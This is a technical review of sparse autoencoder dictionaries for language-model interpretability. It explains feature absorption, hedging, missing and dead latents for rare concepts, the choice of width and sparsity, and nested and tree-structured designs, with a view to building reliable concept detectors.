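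People usually work out what a latent means by reading the texts on which it fires most strongly. Public sites such as Neuronpedia list these examples for every latent in many dictionaries. For the S latent, they would be words starting with S. Readers can't tell from the list that the latent doesn't fire on "short", because the list includes only words on which it does fire.

Such a list gives some evidence about precision, at least for strong activations, but none about recall. With full absorption in the example above, every firing of the general latent is correct, so a reviewer could read thousands of them without finding an error, even though the latent misses a fifth of the concept's cases. Partial absorption is no easier to see, because the weak firings are at the bottom of the ranking. The specific latent's examples don't suggest that it also carries the first letter, because they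 are all variants of "short".

*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) treats absorption as one cause of poor sensitivity, in which a latent often fails to fire on text similar to the text that activates it. Another cause is specific to TopK dictionaries. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) warns that a latent with coherent top examples may fail to fire on a paraphrase. If its score is barely in the top k, a small change in wording can push it out, even if no other latent has absorbed its concept.

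Measuring recall requires examples of the concept that were chosen without using the latent. These are easy to collect for first letters, because a word's spelling supplies the label. This is largely why the best measurements of absorption come from spelling.

### How often it happens

Chanin and colleagues generalised the "short" experiment into a measure called the absorption rate. For each letter, they proceed as follows:

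1. They find the letter's main latents with a k-sparse probe, adding a latent only if it raises F1 by more than 0.03.
2. They collect the words that a linear probe on the raw activations classifies correctly but on which all the main latents are silent, and take a random 200 if there are more.
3. For each of these words, they estimate how much switching off each active latent would reduce the model's preference for the right letter.
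4. They count the word as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe, and its effect is at least 1.0 larger than the next latent's.

$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{words counted as absorbed}}{\text{words the linear probe classifies correctly}}$$

The thresholds are rough midpoints of ranges that gave the team similar results. For the threshold on the lead over the next latent, the team judged that any value from 0.5 to 3.0 would work.

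They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and some that they trained on two other small models. In Gemma Scope, the absorption rate rose with both width and sparsity, and it varied widely between letters. First-letter latents in sparser SAEs tended to have high precision and low recall, while those in denser SAEs tended to have the reverse, and no latent performed as well as the linear probe.

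These rates come from a single spelling task, and Chanin and colleagues could measure them only up to layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. In later layers, the model has already copied the first letter from the word's position to the position where it gives the answer, so switching off a latent at the word has little effect. Absorption may well continue in those layers. The rates are probably also too low, since the method doesn't count cases where several latents share the absorbed direction or where a main latent still fires weakly.

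The method can also err in the other direction. In the invented example of L words, the third latent, for words in all capitals, raised F1 by only 0.02, so it wouldn't count as a main latent. If it carried the L direction, the method would record those words as absorbed, although most people would call this a small split. Either way, the detector would fail to flag those words.

*SAEBench* replaces the ablation with a calculation of how much of the probe's direction in the activation comes from the other latents. This works in every layer, but it no longer shows that the model uses the latent in question. It is also unclear how noisy the score is. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) tested six of the benchmark's measures for reliability but left out absorption, because it diagnoses one particular fault and isn't a general measure of quality. Small differences in absorption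 between two dictionaries therefore deserve some caution.

### Overlap as well as hierarchy

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) repeated the spelling test on 36 dictionaries for one layer of Gemma 2 2B, using nearly 169,000 tokens. The widest TopK dictionaries, with about 65,000 latents, had absorption rates of 22% to 32% when 20 to 40 latents were active per token. The rate was at most 2.4% in TopK dictionaries with 160 or more active latents per token, and at most 7.8% in plain ReLU dictionaries.

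ReLU dictionaries can have low absorption rates and still have very poor recall. In the sparsest ones, a letter's main latents fired on as little as 9% of its tokens, but no other latent took over the letter's direction, so the misses didn't count as absorption. Some misses may occur because the language model itself represents the letter only weakly. This seems to be true of Indonesian verbs starting with "ber-", which latents for B often missed. Absorption explained almost none of these cases.

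An absorbing latent can also fire on words outside the general concept, unlike in the "short" pattern. Zhang, Lin and colleagues found 7,067 absorbing latents, and about half of the tokens these latents fired on didn't start with the letter in question. In one dictionary, the main S latent missed 682 test tokens, and a single latent for the letters "st" absorbed 306 of them. That latent also fires on tokens such as "isStatic" and "RestController", where "st" comes later in the word.

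The strict hierarchy in the proof therefore covers only some of the cases that occur in practice. A gap may only require two concepts to overlap, with the more specific latent carrying both directions on the text they share. This makes gaps harder to predict. A developer checking a toxicity filter could list the types of toxic text and test each one. But if overlap is enough, the filter might also miss toxic song lyrics, even though most lyrics aren't toxic.

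In TopK dictionaries, a general latent often has a positive score on the tokens it misses, but the score is too low to make the cutoff. With 20 latents active, the general latent's score was positive on 85% to 96% of the tokens where only a more specific latent fired, compared with 2% to 12% for a random latent. When the limit was 80 or more, the tokens it still missed were not near misses, since it typically ranked between 500th and 2,900th on them.

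Denser dictionaries had far fewer of these misses. In the widest TopK dictionaries, the letter's general latent fired in 41% of the cases where a more specific latent fired when 40 latents were active per token, 91% when 160 were active, and 99% when 640 were active. But with 640 active, the general latent also fired on at least half of the tokens for each of about nine letters, so it was hardly a detector for a single letter.

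### Beyond spelling

A word's first letter is an unusual concept because it groups words by spelling, regardless of meaning. Dalili and Mahdavi extended the test to ten families of words in GPT-2 Small, including weekdays, countries, colours, languages and animals. For each family, they trained a linear probe to recognise its members in ordinary text and selected the main latents with a k-sparse probe. They then used the *SAEBench* version of the measure to check whether other latents supplied the family's direction.

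They report two scores. Full absorption is the share of correctly probed cases where all the main latents are silent and another latent supplies at least 40% of the family's direction. Mean absorption also gives partial credit when the main latents still fire but other latents supply part of the direction. With 120 latents active per token, three standard SAE designs gave these ranges:

| Concepts | Full absorption | Mean absorption |
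|---|---|---|
| First letters | 21–35% | 22–38% |
| Word families | 25–30% | 46–55% |

Absorption clearly isn't limited to spelling, but the "short" case doesn't show that these figures measure only absorption. A family may have no general latent, only separate latents for Monday, Tuesday and so on. If a rare member's latent adds too little to F1 to count among the main ones, the test records that member's cases as absorbed when they are really split. The scores also vary a lot between training runs. For the TopK design, mean absorption on word families was 53%, with a standard deviation of 18 percentage points over three runs.

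Sparser dictionaries didn't always do worse here either. As the number of active latents rose from 60 to 240, full absorption of first letters fell in the TopK design but rose in the other two, and mean absorption of word families rose in all three. This conflicts with the pattern in Gemma 2 2B, but the studies used different models, SAE designs and scoring, so it's hard to say which difference is responsible. Until someone explains the conflict, a developer shouldn't assume that a denser dictionary will fix absorption for a particular concept.

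There is also some evidence from SAEs trained on images. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) examine how well latents form hierarchies of general and specific concepts. An image that activates a latent for tennis rackets, for example, should also activate the latent for tennis. They distinguish hard absorption, where the general latent switches off, from soft absorption, where it gets weaker as the specific one gets stronger, and find that both systematically damaged the hierarchies. Soft absorption causes more trouble for a detector with a threshold, because the clearest examples of a specific case could give the general latent its weakest activations.

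A sparsity penalty can also eliminate the specific latents and keep the general one. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, call this absorption too, although it is nearly the reverse of what happens to "short". They consider *k* specific concepts that appear together and share a general direction, each adding a distinct part of size α. With a penalty of λ for every active latent, using one latent per concept costs λ*k* and leaves no error. Using only the general latent costs λ plus an error of α²*k*, which is cheaper when

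$$\lambda \ge \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k - 1}$$

For α = 0.5, the penalty has to reach 0.5 if two of the concepts appear together, but only 0.33 if four do. Concepts that differ little from their neighbours and often appear alongside them are therefore the most likely to lose their latents. TopK SAEs trained on artificial data of this kind made the switch where the formula predicts in 12 of 16 settings. In the other four, the dictionaries kept the general latent along with some specific ones. After the switch, a detector for the general concept would work well, but a detector for a specific concept would have no latent to use.

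## Which concepts get no latent at all

Templeton and colleagues measured how often concepts are missing from a dictionary by using families of concepts whose members are easy to list. They gave Claude 3 Sonnet a prompt ending with the concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five latents with the highest activations on the last token. The model then wrote an explanation of what each latent fires on, and a person judged whether any explanation identified the concept, or part of it, as the most important thing. An explanation about mid-20th-century physicists "such as" Feynman would fail, but changing "such as" to "especially" would make it just pass.

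Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough when asked, and could name tens of streets in many of them. But in the dictionary with 34 million latents, "Scaling Monosemanticity" found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs, which leaves roughly 13 of the 32 without one.

This procedure can miss latents that exist, since a latent with the sixth-highest activation or a bad explanation counts as absent. It can also overstate coverage by counting a latent for part of a concept as a success, even though a detector built on that latent would still have a coverage gap.

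### How rare is too rare

Whether a concept has its own latent depends heavily on how often it appears in the training text. Templeton and colleagues took 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They chose single words with few other meanings and counted how often each appeared in text similar to the SAEs' training data. (The count has some errors, since a search for the element lead also finds the verb.)

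They found that a concept has an even chance of a latent when its frequency is slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. A latent counts as live if it fired at least once on a sample of ten million tokens. The threshold was similar in all four categories, and the rule held for all three dictionaries:

| Width | Dead latents | Live latents | Frequency for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
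| 1 million | 2% | 1.0 million | about once in 1 million tokens |
| 4 million | 35% | 2.7 million | about once in 2.7 million tokens |
| 34 million | 65% | 12 million | about once in 12 million tokens |

The chance of a latent rises gradually with frequency, so some concepts below the threshold have latents and some above it don't.

By this rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live latents, over 80 times as many as the widest dictionary had. If an SAE must also encounter each concept a fixed number of times to learn it, the training data has to grow by the same factor. Training compute is proportional to width times training steps, so it would then rise roughly 7,000-fold.

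It is hard to say how many concepts are that rare. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah points out that the widest dictionary had latents for some San Francisco neighbourhoods, while the model also had information about small coffee shops and street intersections there. Olah guesses that each neighbourhood has a hundred or more such places, which suggests that the model has at least a hundred times as many features as the dictionary found. But this assumes that each coffee shop has its own feature, and the model might instead represent one as a combination of more general features.

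Restricted content is often rare in this sense. Phone numbers and home addresses are common in web text, so a wide dictionary probably has latents for these categories, but the name of an obscure toxin or a private individual may have none. A compound mentioned once in 100 million tokens would have to be mentioned about eight times as often to have an even chance of getting a latent in the 34-million-latent dictionary. A developer who searches for latents for a list of banned compounds will tend to find them for the famous ones, and a test set made of famous ones will then show good recall. A k-sparse probe won't reveal that a latent is missing either, because it returns k latents whether or not any of them represents the concept.

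Whether a concept gets a latent may depend on how often it appears in the SAE's training text rather than the model's, and a developer can change the SAE's training text. Templeton and colleagues couldn't check this, because they trained their SAEs on much the same mixture of text as the model. However, in *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) found that further training on text from one field gave an SAE latents for more of that field's rare terms.

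### Why common concepts come first

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, derive the preference for common concepts from the training loss. Suppose that each concept is a single direction that is either present at full strength or absent. When concept *i* is present, the loss is 1 if it has no latent and λ if it has one, where λ is the sparsity cost. If the concept appears on a share *p*ᵢ of tokens, giving it a latent lowers the average loss by

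$$p_i(1 - \lambda)$$

The saving is largest for common concepts, so the best use of *N* latents is to give one to each of the *N* most common concepts.

Templeton and colleagues speculate that Zipf's law helps explain why, as they observed, the rarest concept to get a latent has a frequency proportional to 1/*N*. Under this law, the *n*th most common item in a collection is about 1/*n* as frequent as the most common one. *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) provides some support, having measured how often latents fire in three TopK dictionaries. Over the middle of the range, firing rates fell roughly as 1/*n* to the power of 1.0 to 1.2, close to Zipf's law, though the least-used latents fired even less often than that. However, the frequencies of latents may differ from those of the model's features.

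Trained SAEs can do much worse than the best allocation of latents. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known features. The most common feature was present in about one input in 16, and the rarest in one in 300,000. They trained SAEs with exactly 3,200 latents and set the number of active latents to match the data, so every feature could have had its own latent. Three of the four SAE designs learned only 7% to 9% of the features, and the fourth, TopK, learned 43%. In every case, almost all the learned features were among the most common.

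All four designs still explained about 71% of the variance in the activations, so a developer who looked only at reconstruction would not have known that most features were missing. The exact shares probably don't carry over to language models, because this test packs 3,200 features into 100 dimensions. Rarity can't explain all of the failures, because when the team made every feature equally common, three of the designs learned almost none of them, while the TopK SAE learned nearly all.

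Common concepts can also take more than one latent each. As with the many latents for San Francisco, an SAE may keep dividing a concept it has already learned while rarer ones have none. Michaud and colleagues study this for concepts that need several dimensions, where each additional latent improves the reconstruction a little. They assume that the *i*th most common concept has a frequency proportional to 1/*i*^(1+α), and that its loss falls as *n*^(−β) when it has *n* latents. If β is smaller than α, the number of concepts with at least one latent grows as

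$$D(N) \propto N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

For example, with α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, ten times as many latents would cover only about 5.4 times as many concepts. In one of the paper's simulations, most of the latents went to a single common concept of this kind, and a dictionary of 100 million latents covered only 3 million concepts.

Michaud and colleagues don't know whether this happens in real models. If feature frequencies match those of the latents in the TopK dictionaries, α is at most about 0.2, and crowding out would happen only if the loss fell very slowly with each added latent. In their experiments with artificial data, SAEs kept subdividing a concept when its points all lay at the same distance from the origin, but largely stopped when the distance varied. This is mildly reassuring, because concepts in a real model probably vary in strength, and so in distance from the origin.

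### Dead latents

A large share of the latents in Templeton and colleagues' widest dictionary, from 2024, were dead, but better training has since removed much of this problem in some models. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with no dead latents on every language model they tried. For some protein and image models, most of the SAE's latents were still dead under the best settings.

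They trace the difference to the average activation, μ. Before training, a latent with encoder weights *w* computes

$$w \cdot a = w \cdot \mu + w \cdot (a - \mu)$$

The first term is the same for every input. If it is large and negative, no input can bring the total above zero, so the latent never fires and receives no training signal from the ordinary loss. Simon and colleagues define γ as the size of the average activation divided by the typical variation around it. For 100,000 inputs, the expected share of latents that start out dead in this way is

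$$\Phi(-4.26/\gamma)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is about one in 100,000 for γ = 1, 20% for γ = 5, and 39% for γ = 15. In a TopK SAE, many more latents can die because they never reach the top k. Subtracting the average activation before training removes the constant term, and on the protein model AlphaFold3 this cut the initial share of dead latents from 98% to under 5%.

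If all 34 million latents in the dictionary were live, the rule would put the threshold at about once in 34 million tokens. That would help with many concepts, but a concept seen once in a billion tokens would still be about 30 times too rare. It is also unclear whether the fix works at that width, since the dictionaries Simon and colleagues use as examples have at most about 32,000 latents. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still describes dead latents as common. One cause it gives, which would get worse in wider dictionaries, is that once some latents capture the common patterns, the others have difficulty learning anything useful to add.

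Some definitions of a dead latent can include working latents for rare concepts. Templeton and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it never fired in a sample of ten million tokens. A latent that fires at random, on average once in 12 million tokens, has a 43% chance of meeting that definition. The review gives a firing rate below 0.01% as an example of a cutoff, though it adds that the cutoff should vary with the setting. Under that cutoff, any latent that fires on fewer than one token in 10,000 would count as dead, including most latents for specific names. A developer who deletes dead latents to save memory could therefore delete the ones that a filter for rare content needs.

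### Several broad latents in place of one

A model can represent a concept through a combination of broader features, so a missing latent doesn't necessarily mean that the dictionary has lost the information. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which a latent for large cities that aren't capitals and a latent for places in New York State could specify together. (Buffalo arguably fits too, which shows how easily such a combination can be slightly too broad.)

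A detector can use this only if it requires the latents to fire together. A rule that flags text when any chosen latent fires would flag Chicago because it is a large city and Albany because it is in New York State. The latents also have to fire on the same token, or at least close together. If the detector first pools each latent over the whole text, an article that mentions Chicago in one paragraph and Albany in another will look as if it were about New York City.

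Two broad latents may not be enough to detect a rare concept. For example, a concept might appear on one token in ten million, and two latents might each fire on all of those tokens and on one token in 1,000 overall. If the latents are otherwise independent, both fire by chance on about one token in a million, so the detector raises ten false alarms for each correct flag. Adding a third such latent cuts the chance overlap to one token in a billion, and about 99% of flags are then correct. But related latents fire together much more often than independent ones, so a real detector would need more latents or more selective ones. It would also miss the concept whenever any of the required latents failed to fire.

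Some evidence suggests that groups of latents cover concepts better than single ones. In the *Circuits Updates*, researchers at Anthropic had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate 160,000 short pieces of text for their relevance to each of four concepts, then checked which latents fired on the most relevant ones. The latents that Templeton and colleagues had presented for brain science, transit infrastructure and tourist attractions usually didn't fire on text about those subjects. Other latents often fired instead, such as one that responds near the word "brain". The researchers thought that several latents together represented each broad topic, but they couldn't explain all the clear examples this way. The fourth concept, the Golden Gate Bridge, has a well-known latent but appeared too rarely in about 20 million tokens of text to be tested.

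*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) finds a similar pattern in SAEs trained on images. Groups of latents matched labelled bird attributes better than single latents did. For one very rare attribute, purple underparts, the closest match retrieved four images, and none of them showed it. Matching scores rose with dictionary width even for untrained SAEs, so when a latent in a wide dictionary seems to fit a concept on a few examples, the fit may be a coincidence.

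Information that the latents miss may still be present in the raw activations. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, tested this with 16,384 artificial features, each a single direction, and SAEs of only 4,096 latents, so at least three quarters of the features had no latent of their own. Linear probes trained on the activations reached an average F1 of 0.97 on the 4,096 most common features. The latents of the best SAE averaged about 0.88 on the features they matched most closely, so even latents that clearly corresponded to a feature lost information that a probe could use. The comparison doesn't include probes for the rarest features, for which a developer would also have the fewest labelled examples.

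### What stays in the residual

When a concept has no latent of its own, any information about it that the broader latents don't capture is in the SAE residual, where a detector that reads only latents can't use it. A classifier can take the residual as an extra input. Templeton and colleagues' dictionaries left up to 35% of the activation variance in the residual. That figure doesn't measure the share of concepts that are missing, because some of the residual comes from errors in the strengths of latents that did fire, and some may be noise.

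Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, separate some of these sources by testing how well a linear function of the activation predicts the residual. Suppose a missing concept has direction *y*, of length 1, at right angles to every direction in the dictionary. It then contributes

$$(y \cdot a)\,y$$

to the residual, which is a linear function of the activation *a*. The SAE's own errors depend on which latents passed their thresholds, so a linear function should predict them less well.

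In tests on public dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, a linear function of the activation predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the residual, depending on the dictionary, and about half in a typical case. The function was fitted on 150,000 activations and tested on another 97,000. A second linear function predicted 70% to 95% of the variance in the residual's squared length. The size of a dictionary's reconstruction error on a token is therefore mostly predictable from the activation alone.

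The SAE's reconstructions were about 10% too short, which is easy to predict but doesn't fully explain the predictable error. If it did, the predicted residual would point in the same direction as the activation, with a cosine similarity near 1. Engels and colleagues found a similarity of about 0.5.

The predictable part also shrank as dictionaries got wider, as expected if it contains concepts that wider dictionaries learn. The unpredictable part stayed about the same in the middle layers when sparsity was held fixed. The team then trained a new SAE on each part. The one trained on the predictable part left 54% of the variance unexplained, compared with 59% for the other, and its latents scored about 5 percentage points higher on an automated interpretability test. These differences are small. Engels and colleagues also think that the predictable part includes some dense signals that an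 SAE can't represent with a few latents, so its size doesn't measure how many concepts are missing.

Wider dictionaries had large errors on mostly the same tokens as narrower ones. For pairs of dictionaries on one layer of Gemma 2 9B, with about 60 latents active per token, multiplying the smaller dictionary's error on each token by a single constant predicted the larger dictionary's errors well, though less accurately when the two widths were far apart. A wider dictionary may thus add latents for many rare concepts and still reconstruct the same passages poorly. Before training a large dictionary, a developer can use the small one to check whether a filter's missed cases are concentrated in those passages. If they are, the developer has reason to doubt that more width will fix them.

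## Choosing or training the dictionary

Developers building a detector can download a public dictionary or train a new one. Either way, they must choose a width and an L0, and a setting that fixes one kind of gap often causes another. Newer training methods ease some of these trade-offs, and developers who train their own dictionary can also choose the training text.

### Width

A dictionary too narrow to have specific latents avoids absorption, which requires a specific latent that takes over some of a general latent's cases. But *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that narrow dictionaries have a different fault. When two features are correlated and the dictionary has room for only one, the latent for that one takes on part of the other's direction. The paper calls this feature hedging. The reconstruction error causes it, whereas the sparsity penalty causes absorption.

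An SAE with a single latent is enough to show why. Let *g* be the direction of a general feature and *s* that of a specific feature that never appears without it, with both directions of length 1 and at right angles. The latent uses one direction, also of length 1, for encoding and decoding, and θ is its angle from *g* towards *s*. The squared error is then sin²θ on tokens with only the general feature and 1 − sin 2θ on tokens with both. If these tokens make up shares *p*₁₀ and *p*₁₁ of the text, the expected error is

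$$p_{10}\sin^2\theta + p_{11}(1 - \sin 2\theta)$$

which is lowest when

$$\tan 2\theta = \frac{2p_{11}}{p_{10}}$$

For shares of 20% and 5%, the best angle is about 13 degrees, and the error is 24% lower than for a latent that points along *g*. At the best angle, the latent contains about a quarter as much of *s* as of *g*. The team found roughly the same proportion when they trained a one-latent SAE on data with these shares, and a stronger L1 penalty didn't remove the *s* component.

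With a second latent, an SAE trained on the same data would show feature absorption, and the general latent would not fire on tokens with both features. With only one latent, that latent fires more strongly on those tokens (about 1.20) than on tokens with only the general feature (0.97). A detector with a threshold of 1 would catch the tokens with both features and miss all those with only the general feature.

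Hedging can also occur between features that don't form a hierarchy. If two features are negatively correlated, the latent for one includes a negative component of the other and fires more weakly when both are present. For example, if home addresses seldom appear in computer code, a latent for addresses might respond weakly to an address inside a program. In the team's experiments, a strong L1 penalty could prevent hedging between positively correlated features if the correlation was weak enough, but it didn't prevent hedging between negatively correlated ones.

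To measure hedging in language-model SAEs, the team added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training it, alongside a control copy without the new latents. If an old latent contained part of a feature that now has a separate latent, the old latent's decoder direction should lose that part. The team measured how far the old directions moved along the new ones and subtracted their movement along random directions. In SAEs with 128 to 65,536 latents trained on Gemma 2 2B, hedging was far worse at 4,096 latents and below, but it stayed above zero at every width.

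A wider dictionary hedges less but has more specific latents that can split or absorb a broad concept. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues saw absorption rise with width in Gemma Scope. *SAEBench* reports that larger dictionaries often did worse on practical tasks despite their lower training loss. The effect of width on absorption was less regular in Dalili and Mahdavi's GPT-2 Small dictionaries. With 60 latents active per token, full absorption of first letters in TopK dictionaries rose from 17% at 12,288 latents to 22% at 24,576 and 25.5% at 49,152. In BatchTopK dictionaries, which keep the largest activations across a batch of tokens, so the number of active latents can vary by token, it fell from 21% to 15% and then rose to 19%.

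A sensible way to choose a dictionary's width is to start from the rarest concept the detector has to catch. By Templeton and colleagues' rule, a concept that appears once in a million tokens has about an even chance of having a latent in a dictionary with a million live latents. A dictionary several times wider improves that chance. Widening it further does little for this concept and makes the SAE more likely to split the broad concepts that the detector also relies on.

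### Sparsity

L0 shifts the balance between precision and recall. In the first-letter tests, latents in sparser (lower-L0) dictionaries tended to have high precision and low recall, while those in denser dictionaries tended to have the reverse.

Researchers have mostly treated L0 as a free choice and compared SAEs by how well they reconstruct activations at each value. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue that L0 has a correct value and that most commonly used SAEs fall below it. Their main test uses artificial activations with 50 mutually orthogonal features, of which 11 are present on average. An SAE with an L0 of 11 learned all the features. One with an L0 of 18 still learned many of them correctly, but in one with an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture of features.

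The cause is much the same as in hedging, except that the SAE runs short of active latents instead of total latents. If it can't use a separate latent for each feature present, it reconstructs the input better when each latent also carries some of the features that usually occur with its own. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE with exactly the right directions, so choosing between them by reconstruction error would mean picking the wrong dictionary. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that the right dictionary isn't a local minimum when L0 is too low, so training moves away from it even if it starts there.

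Latents in sparse dictionaries have high precision despite these mixtures, probably because a small unwanted component rarely makes a latent fire by itself when the cutoff is high. A negative component can still push a true case below the cutoff, so the mixtures would mainly reduce recall.

The true number of active features in a language model is unknown, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a check that doesn't require it. Latents that mix the same features point in more similar directions, so they average the cosine similarity, ignoring its sign, over all pairs of decoder directions *w* in a dictionary of *h* latents:

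$$c_{dec} = \frac{2}{h(h-1)} \sum_{i<j} |\cos(w_i, w_j)|$$

In the artificial data, this average was lowest at the true L0. On Gemma 2 2B, the L0 the method picked also gave the best k-sparse probing performance. A developer can also use the check on public dictionaries by comparing ones that differ only in L0.

The check may mislead when the dictionary is meant for detectors, because it treats any similarity between latents as a sign of mixing. Latents for neighbouring years or related toxins may point in similar directions simply because the concepts are related. The check also gives one L0 for the whole dictionary, which may not be the best value for a particular concept. If the right L0 is uncertain, the experiments suggest starting with a high one. When the team began training with an L0 of 20 and lowered it to 11, the SAE learned the correct features, but when they began at 2 and raised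 it to 11, many latents stayed wrong.

### Nested dictionaries

The conflict over width comes from asking one dictionary to represent both general and specific concepts while rewarding it only for its combined output. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, change the reward. Their design, which takes its name from Russian nesting dolls, trains several dictionaries inside one another:

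1. Put the latents in a fixed order and choose a series of cutoffs. In the main experiment, a dictionary of 65,536 latents had cutoffs at 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536.
2. Encode the activation once, with the usual limit on active latents.
3. Reconstruct it five times, first from the active latents among the first 2,048, then from those among the first 6,144, and so on up to the full dictionary.
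4. Train on the sum of the five squared errors, plus a small term that revives dead latents.

Because the first 2,048 latents have to reconstruct every activation without the later ones, they do best by representing common, general concepts. Suppose one of them represents words starting with S, and a later latent represents "short". If the S latent did not activate on "short", the smallest dictionary would lose the S direction on that word, because the "short" latent, which could supply it, is not in that dictionary.

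The two-feature example makes the difference precise. On tokens with both features, let the general latent fire at 1 − *d*, with the specific latent supplying the missing amount *d* of the general direction. In an ordinary SAE, the L1 penalty favours *d* = 1, which is full absorption. Now put the general latent in an inner dictionary and the specific one outside it, with a penalty of λ at both levels. The loss on these tokens becomes

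$$(1 + d^2) + \lambda(1 - d) + \lambda(2 - d)$$

where the first bracket is the inner dictionary's squared error. This is lowest at *d* = λ. With λ = 0.1, the general latent keeps 90% of its activation.

The 1 in that bracket is the specific feature, which the inner dictionary has no latent for. The calculation above holds the general latent's direction fixed, but during training the latent can tilt towards the specific feature to reduce this error, just as in the one-latent SAE. Chanin and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs hedge more, since each inner dictionary acts like a narrow SAE. They could improve the balance between hedging and absorption by adjusting how much each level's error counts, but they couldn't eliminate either. The weights need to be chosen carefully, because absorption got worse when Bussmann and colleagues gave more weight to the larger dictionaries.

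Their main results come from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, where they compared the design with six others on the *SAEBench* tests. At an L0 of 40, it did as follows against the BatchTopK design it was based on:

| Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate for first letters | 49% | 5% |
| Main latents per letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance in activations explained | 72% | 70% |

Training took about 50% longer with five nested dictionaries. The team ran 35 classification tasks, covering professions, sentiment, languages, code and news, with a probe limited to the single best latent. Matryoshka latents beat BatchTopK latents at every L0 and beat all the other designs at lower L0s. When the team increased the width from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, Matryoshka dictionaries held steady or improved on almost every test, while other designs often got worse.

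The order of the latents also helps in finding a detector for a broad concept, since general latents should be among the first few thousand. In a small model trained on children's stories, an ordinary dictionary of 300 latents had one for female words such as "she", "girl" and "Lily". In an ordinary dictionary of 1,000, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka dictionary of 25,000 had both a latent for all the female words and separate latents for individual names.

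But the benefit hasn't carried over to every model. In Dalili and Mahdavi's comparison on GPT-2 Small, Matryoshka dictionaries with an L0 of 60 had a full absorption rate of 19% on first letters, between the rates for BatchTopK and TopK. At an L0 of 120 the rate was 35%, compared with 21% for BatchTopK and 23% for TopK, and at 240 it reached 47%. Matryoshka did better on word families such as weekdays and colours, with 18% at an L0 of 60 against 27% to 30% for the others. *Tree SAE* also tested GPT-2 Small, at L0 values from 32 to 80, and found that Matryoshka clearly beat TopK on first letters. The two tests used different layers, training text and L0 values. Developers should therefore measure absorption in the dictionary they plan to use rather than rely on the name of its design.

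A dictionary trained with nesting has an encoder and decoder of the usual form, so existing detector code will run on it, but a developer has to read the release notes to find out how it was trained. The dictionaries released with *SAEBench* include Matryoshka ones for Gemma 2 2B. Google DeepMind also used nested training for Gemma Scope 2, its collection for the Gemma 3 models.

### Trees, groups and reusable latents

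A Matryoshka dictionary puts general latents before specific ones but doesn't record which specific latent belongs to which general one. *Tree SAE* records this by arranging the latents in levels and assigning each latent below the top level a parent from an earlier level. A latent can fire only if its parent also fires. As in the Matryoshka design, the levels up to any point must reconstruct the activation by themselves. During training, the method periodically takes latents that have stopped firing and moves them to parents whose inputs still have large errors.

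The parent rule requires a parent to fire whenever one of its children does, so its children can't fully absorb it. The parent may still fire weakly, though, and a detector with a high threshold could miss those cases. Each latent also has only one parent. "Short" both starts with S and describes size, and if its latent belongs under size, the rule doesn't keep the S latent active. And when a parent misses a case, none of its children can fire, including any that might have caught it.

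The paper compared dictionaries of about 24,000 latents on GPT-2 Small. Tree SAEs matched Matryoshka on absorption and splitting, beat TopK on both, and reconstructed activations better than either. They also produced more believable pairs of general and specific latents. Earlier methods treated one latent as the parent of another if it fired whenever the other did. A latent for times of day and weekdays passed this test as the parent of one for "Republican" and "Democrat", because it fired very weakly on political words. *Tree SAE* therefore also requires both latents to point in a direction close to that of a linear probe trained for the specific concept. The main weakness is dead latents. Moving them to new parents cut their share in one level from 8% to almost none in one test, but the paper still lists them as a problem compared with other designs.

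Gaps can also arise because some concepts, such as the ring of weekdays, need several dimensions. Dalili and Mahdavi address this with a subspace-aware SAE, which replaces single latents with groups that each span several dimensions. For every token, the encoder computes a vector of a few numbers for each group, keeps the groups whose vectors have the largest norms, and sets the rest to zero. Sparsity applies only to the number of active groups, so splitting a concept within a group has no benefit. A further penalty discourages groups from using more dimensions than they need.

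On GPT-2 Small they used 4,096 groups of six, with 20 groups active per token, and compared them with standard dictionaries that had the same number of decoder directions and 120 active latents:

| Measure | Best standard design | Subspace-aware |
|---|---|---|
| Full absorption, first letters | 21% | 9% |
| Full absorption, word families | 25% | 11% |
| Accuracy in telling family members apart | 69% | 86% |
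| Model's predictive performance retained | 99.7% | 98.7% |
| How well a written description predicts firing | 88% | 83% |

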